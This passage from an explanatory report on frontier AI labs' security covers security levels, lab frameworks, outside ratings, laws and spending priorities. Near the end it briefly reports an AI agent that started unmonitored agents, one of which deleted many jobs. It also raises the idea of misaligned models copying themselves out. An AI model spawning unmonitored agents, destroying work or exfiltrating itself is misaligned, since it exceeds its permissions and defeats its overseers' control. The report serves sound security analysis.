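Some of these restrictions would affect AI agents less, since agents don't need escorts or carry phones. If agents did most of the research, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, restrictions on human staff would slow a lab down less. The agents would still lose direct web access and have to wait for outside files to clear the staging area.

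## What frontier labs have committed to and how outside reviews rate them

The SL5 draft is voluntary, so a frontier lab's obligations come from its own published safety policy and a few laws. These policies mostly cover what a model can do and how closely to guard it, with much less on doors, phones and repair staff. Most public information about the labs' premises comes from journalists.

### Commitments, recommendations and goals

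Anthropic has published the most detail. In May 2025 it introduced a set of protections called ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4, including measures to protect the weights from attackers without state backing. It hadn't established that the model needed these protections and called the step a precaution. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic expected such measures to include physical security and had to document how a model would meet the standard on a partner's equipment.

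That policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. RAND's SL4, the first level meant to stop most state operations, became an industry-wide recommendation. Anthropic didn't weaken any protection it already had. The industry-wide recommendations come first in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

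Anthropic now publishes its plans for better security in a separate document, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets public goals. One goal was to start ambitious security research projects, which the company calls moonshots. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that public goals are not commitments, because a lab that misses a goal has to explain itself but hasn't broken a promise.

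The other labs' frameworks contain less about security. The table lists the measures in each lab's framework separately from those that the company or journalists have described at its sites.

| Lab and framework | Security the framework sets out | Measures described at its sites |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Stronger controls for models with "High" capabilities, and a halt to development at "Critical" until suitable controls exist | Fingerprint scanners, isolated computers, restricted office areas |
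| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Recommended levels based on RAND's, from SL2 for models that could help with serious attacks to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research | Several layers of entry checks at Google's own datacenters, and shredding of old drives |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Access for a small group only, plus protection against hacking and theft, for the riskiest models | A building that most staff can't enter |
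| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Protection against a motivated thief without state backing | None in the framework |

None of these four frameworks commits a lab to keeping out a determined state today. Google DeepMind's SL4 applies only to a future level of capability, and the company presents it as a recommendation for the whole field. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous category of model only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves Meta to decide how much protection is enough.

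OpenAI has described much stricter datacenter security than its framework requires. In a May 2024 post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, it expected AI datacenters across the industry to need round-the-clock monitoring, two-person rules and a ban on carrying data-bearing devices in or out. These measures come close to what RAND asks for at SL4, but OpenAI didn't say which of them its own datacenters had. OpenAI also rents much of its computing power from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, whose staff would have to enforce a device ban at their sites.

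### Offices, staff and partners

The most specific reports are about offices. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, moved much of its proprietary technology to isolated computers and strengthened security at its datacenters. The newspaper reported on the subject again in November 2026. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the findings of that second report, which rely on a person familiar with each company's plans.

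OpenAI now closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and what the paper calls "tented spaces". It also keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures mainly protect research ideas and do little to protect model weights on servers in another state.

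One of OpenAI's meeting rooms was apparently bugged. Constantin lists the bug among the cases that have drawn Silicon Valley's attention to state espionage, along with a Russian charged with stalking employees of the software company Palantir. A turnstile wouldn't stop an authorised visitor from leaving a bug behind, so RAND's SL3 includes a careful search for unauthorised devices about once a month. None of the labs in the table commits in its framework to a schedule for such searches.

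OpenAI and Anthropic have hired people with experience catching spies. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

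These hires should help guard against attackers recruiting an employee, which RAND's experts rated among the most feasible routes. Counterintelligence officers know how foreign services choose and approach people. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly and monitors them for insider risk. In the filing for its stock market listing, it also warned that it expects more applicants with false identities and that states or competitors could pressure people it has already hired. Companies list risks in such filings to protect themselves from later investor complaints, so the warning doesn't show how often either has happened.

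The labs may also be hiring because they expect limited help from the government. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). A former FBI officer at a lab can recognise a suspicious approach, but no longer has access to the FBI's records or the power to investigate.

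### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter as the source of the rating. Reuters couldn't independently verify the story, and neither company immediately replied to its requests for comment.

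Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council and has examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves, told the paper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the labs' spending on security didn't match the dangers they describe. She thinks they could do much more and that the government should require it.

Anthropic disputed the paper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the precise rating, particularly for physical security. An outsider can look for exposed servers and leaked passwords, interview former employees and read public documents, but would find it much harder to learn whether guards sweep the building every hour or whether the lab or the landlord supplies the guards for a rented hall.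 RAND's SL3 benchmark covers both points.

The lack of access could have made the rating too low or too high. An assessor who can't confirm a measure may not count it, which would make a lab look worse than it is. But an assessor without access also can't see a door that staff prop open or an alarm that nobody answers, which would make a lab look better than it is. "At or just below" SL3 might therefore mean that the labs are missing a few measures, or that RAND didn't have enough evidence of them.

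The rating fits an estimate Thiergart made in May 2025, based on her own contacts with frontier labs. She thought most were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, a few were starting on parts of SL4, and some were much further behind. If both judgements are right, the two labs made limited progress in 18 months, although a lab can add many measures without reaching the next level.

### What Anthropic leaves out of scope

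Anthropic's August 2026 risk report supports the broader claim about states. Faisal writes that it places sophisticated insiders, and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws, out of scope for the current safeguards. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the bar of defending against these attackers, and that it is investing heavily to get there. The company and the reviewers therefore agree that its weights are not safe from a capable state, though they disagree about whether it has fully reached SL3.

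SL3 covers insiders as well as criminals, so a lab that excludes sophisticated insiders and plans only for careless or clumsy ones has arguably not reached it, however good its defences against criminals are. Critics have also objected that "sophisticated insiders" could cover hundreds of people, some of whom don't work for Anthropic. If the phrase includes employees of the cloud companies that host the weights, the exclusion covers many of the technicians who could open a server.

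Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls on the weights, according to a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). They include limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to the weights, a list of programs allowed to run, physical security keys for logging in, and checks that each device is authorised. Administrators with powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. The public version redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which, so readers can't tell which controls work fully.

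All ten controls that Anthropic lists concern logins, software, networks or storage. None covers guards, visitors or phones, though Anthropic may well have such controls and not list them. The two-person approval and the device checks would also hinder someone inside the building who tried to log in to copy the weights, but they wouldn't stop a technician who attached a device to a server's memory.

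Anthropic also gives three reasons why it expects security to become harder, according to ai.rud.is. New computing capacity is being added at providers whose security varies. AI is making attackers more capable faster than defences are improving. And as labs check their customers more carefully and make it harder to train copycat models on their output, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. The first reason applies directly to physical security, because each new provider brings its own guards, contractors and rules.

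An inspection with full access could settle much of the dispute over the ratings. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was beginning to get access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments. The consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, are also evaluating the company. Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. METR's expertise is in models, though, and testing a server hall takes people who know locks, alarms and hidden devices. Giving such a team the same kind of access would provide much better evidence than a rating from outside.

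### What the law asks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, and it doesn't mention visitors, phones or searches. Companies can redact details that would help an attacker.

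SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it has published, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A lab therefore breaks the law if it skips monthly searches for hidden devices that it promised to carry out, but not if it only said it hoped to introduce them. The law may make labs more honest about their security and more cautious about what they promise.

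Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A lab that discovered a spy had copied its model would not normally have to report it, so the public could learn of the theft years later or never.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

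Signatories to the code agree to restrict entry to datacenters and other sensitive workplaces to people who need it, and to inspect these places regularly for unauthorised people and devices. They also agree to set rules for removable media, keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and run background checks on staff and contractors who could access the weights. A company that departs from one of these measures has to achieve the same purpose in another way.

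The code lets each company decide what "regularly" means, which could be weekly or yearly. Each company also chooses which attackers it intends to stop, as long as these include insiders and outsiders without state backing. An earlier draft set SL3 as the minimum, which would have been harder for labs to meet but easier for outsiders to check.

The code also exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is free to download. Because models as strong as Kimi K3 are free, this exemption could cover many closed models. The exemption makes sense for theft but less sense for sabotage, since customers can depend on a model that nobody would bother to steal.

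### Where the next dollar should go

Recent incidents suggest that labs should spend on network security first. In September 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They did it through a bug-hunting programme, which gives outsiders a legitimate way to find and report flaws (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). Their team was much smaller than the ten professionals in RAND's third class of attacker. Guards and shielded walls in California could not have stopped them because they were in another country.

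In April 2026, contractors at companies that label Anthropic's training data exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. ai.rud.is reports that Mythos Preview was reachable for about two weeks, but that nobody got the weights and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered real computer systems during security tests. The cause was a misconfigured test environment at an outside firm, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls this partly a failure of operational security.

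Network controls can also restrain the models themselves. In another incident described by ai.rud.is, an employee's AI agent on a sensitive cluster started further agents that no system was monitoring. They were noticed only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Misaligned models might also try to copy themselves elsewhere, which physical barriers would not prevent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among its measures for blocking such models.

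The order in which a lab spends on security can matter a lot, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a lab has a 40 per cent chance of losing its weights to a remote attack over two years, and a 5 per cent chance of losing them to a physical one. If the two risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.60 × 0.95, or 43 per cent. Halving the remote risk would reduce the total to 24 per cent, while eliminating the physical risk would only reduce it to 40 per cent. Once the remote risk had also fallen to 5 per cent, a dollar spent on either risk would be equally worthwhile if it bought the same reduction.

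The incidents don't prove that remote attacks pose a much larger risk than physical ones. None of them involved the theft of a frontier model's weights, and the public is more likely to learn about a flaw found by bug hunters than about a bribed guard. A state that found the network well defended could also switch to recruiting a technician or tampering with a part. Still, if three outsiders can break into a lab over the internet, the lab has little reason to start with 100-decibel racks.

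The main argument for physical security is that a datacenter is hard to alter once its servers are running, whereas a company can fix a software flaw in days. Edouard Harris, who wrote a 2025 report on datacenter security with his brother, warned in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that dozens of sites might become "stranded assets" because nobody could retrofit them to the necessary standard. The brothers thought even the most advanced sites then under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were probably vulnerable to theft. They also warned that relatively cheap sabotage could disable a datacenter for months.

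In 2025 Thiergart estimated that the work needed for SL5 had to happen within one to two years, and that the industry was already about three years late. Her deadline assumes that AI will soon reach human-level ability and then quickly improve itself. Even if progress is slower, physical security decisions matter now because better network security won't change the location of entrances in the buildings that labs are already leasing and constructing for many years of use.

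If adding a feature to a finished building costs five times as much as including it from the start, including it is cheaper on average whenever the chance of needing it is above one in five. If adding it later costs twice as much, the chance has to be above one in two. This calculation leaves out interest and the risk that the feature will be obsolete by the time the lab needs it. It also assumes that a retrofit is possible, which Harris doubts.

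A lab can hire guards, buy metal detectors and start searching bags within months, so it can delay some of these measures until the threat grows. But before construction, it should plan the room layout, separate routes for maintenance staff, protected cable conduits, and enough space and floor strength for shielded racks. The money for these comes from the construction budget, so they needn't take any from the team that fixes software flaws.

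Staff security is worth funding under either view, because a recruited employee may have both a password and a badge. Ding did not need to break in to commit his theft. Better vetting, fewer people with access and faster searches of upload logs also cost little compared with a new building.
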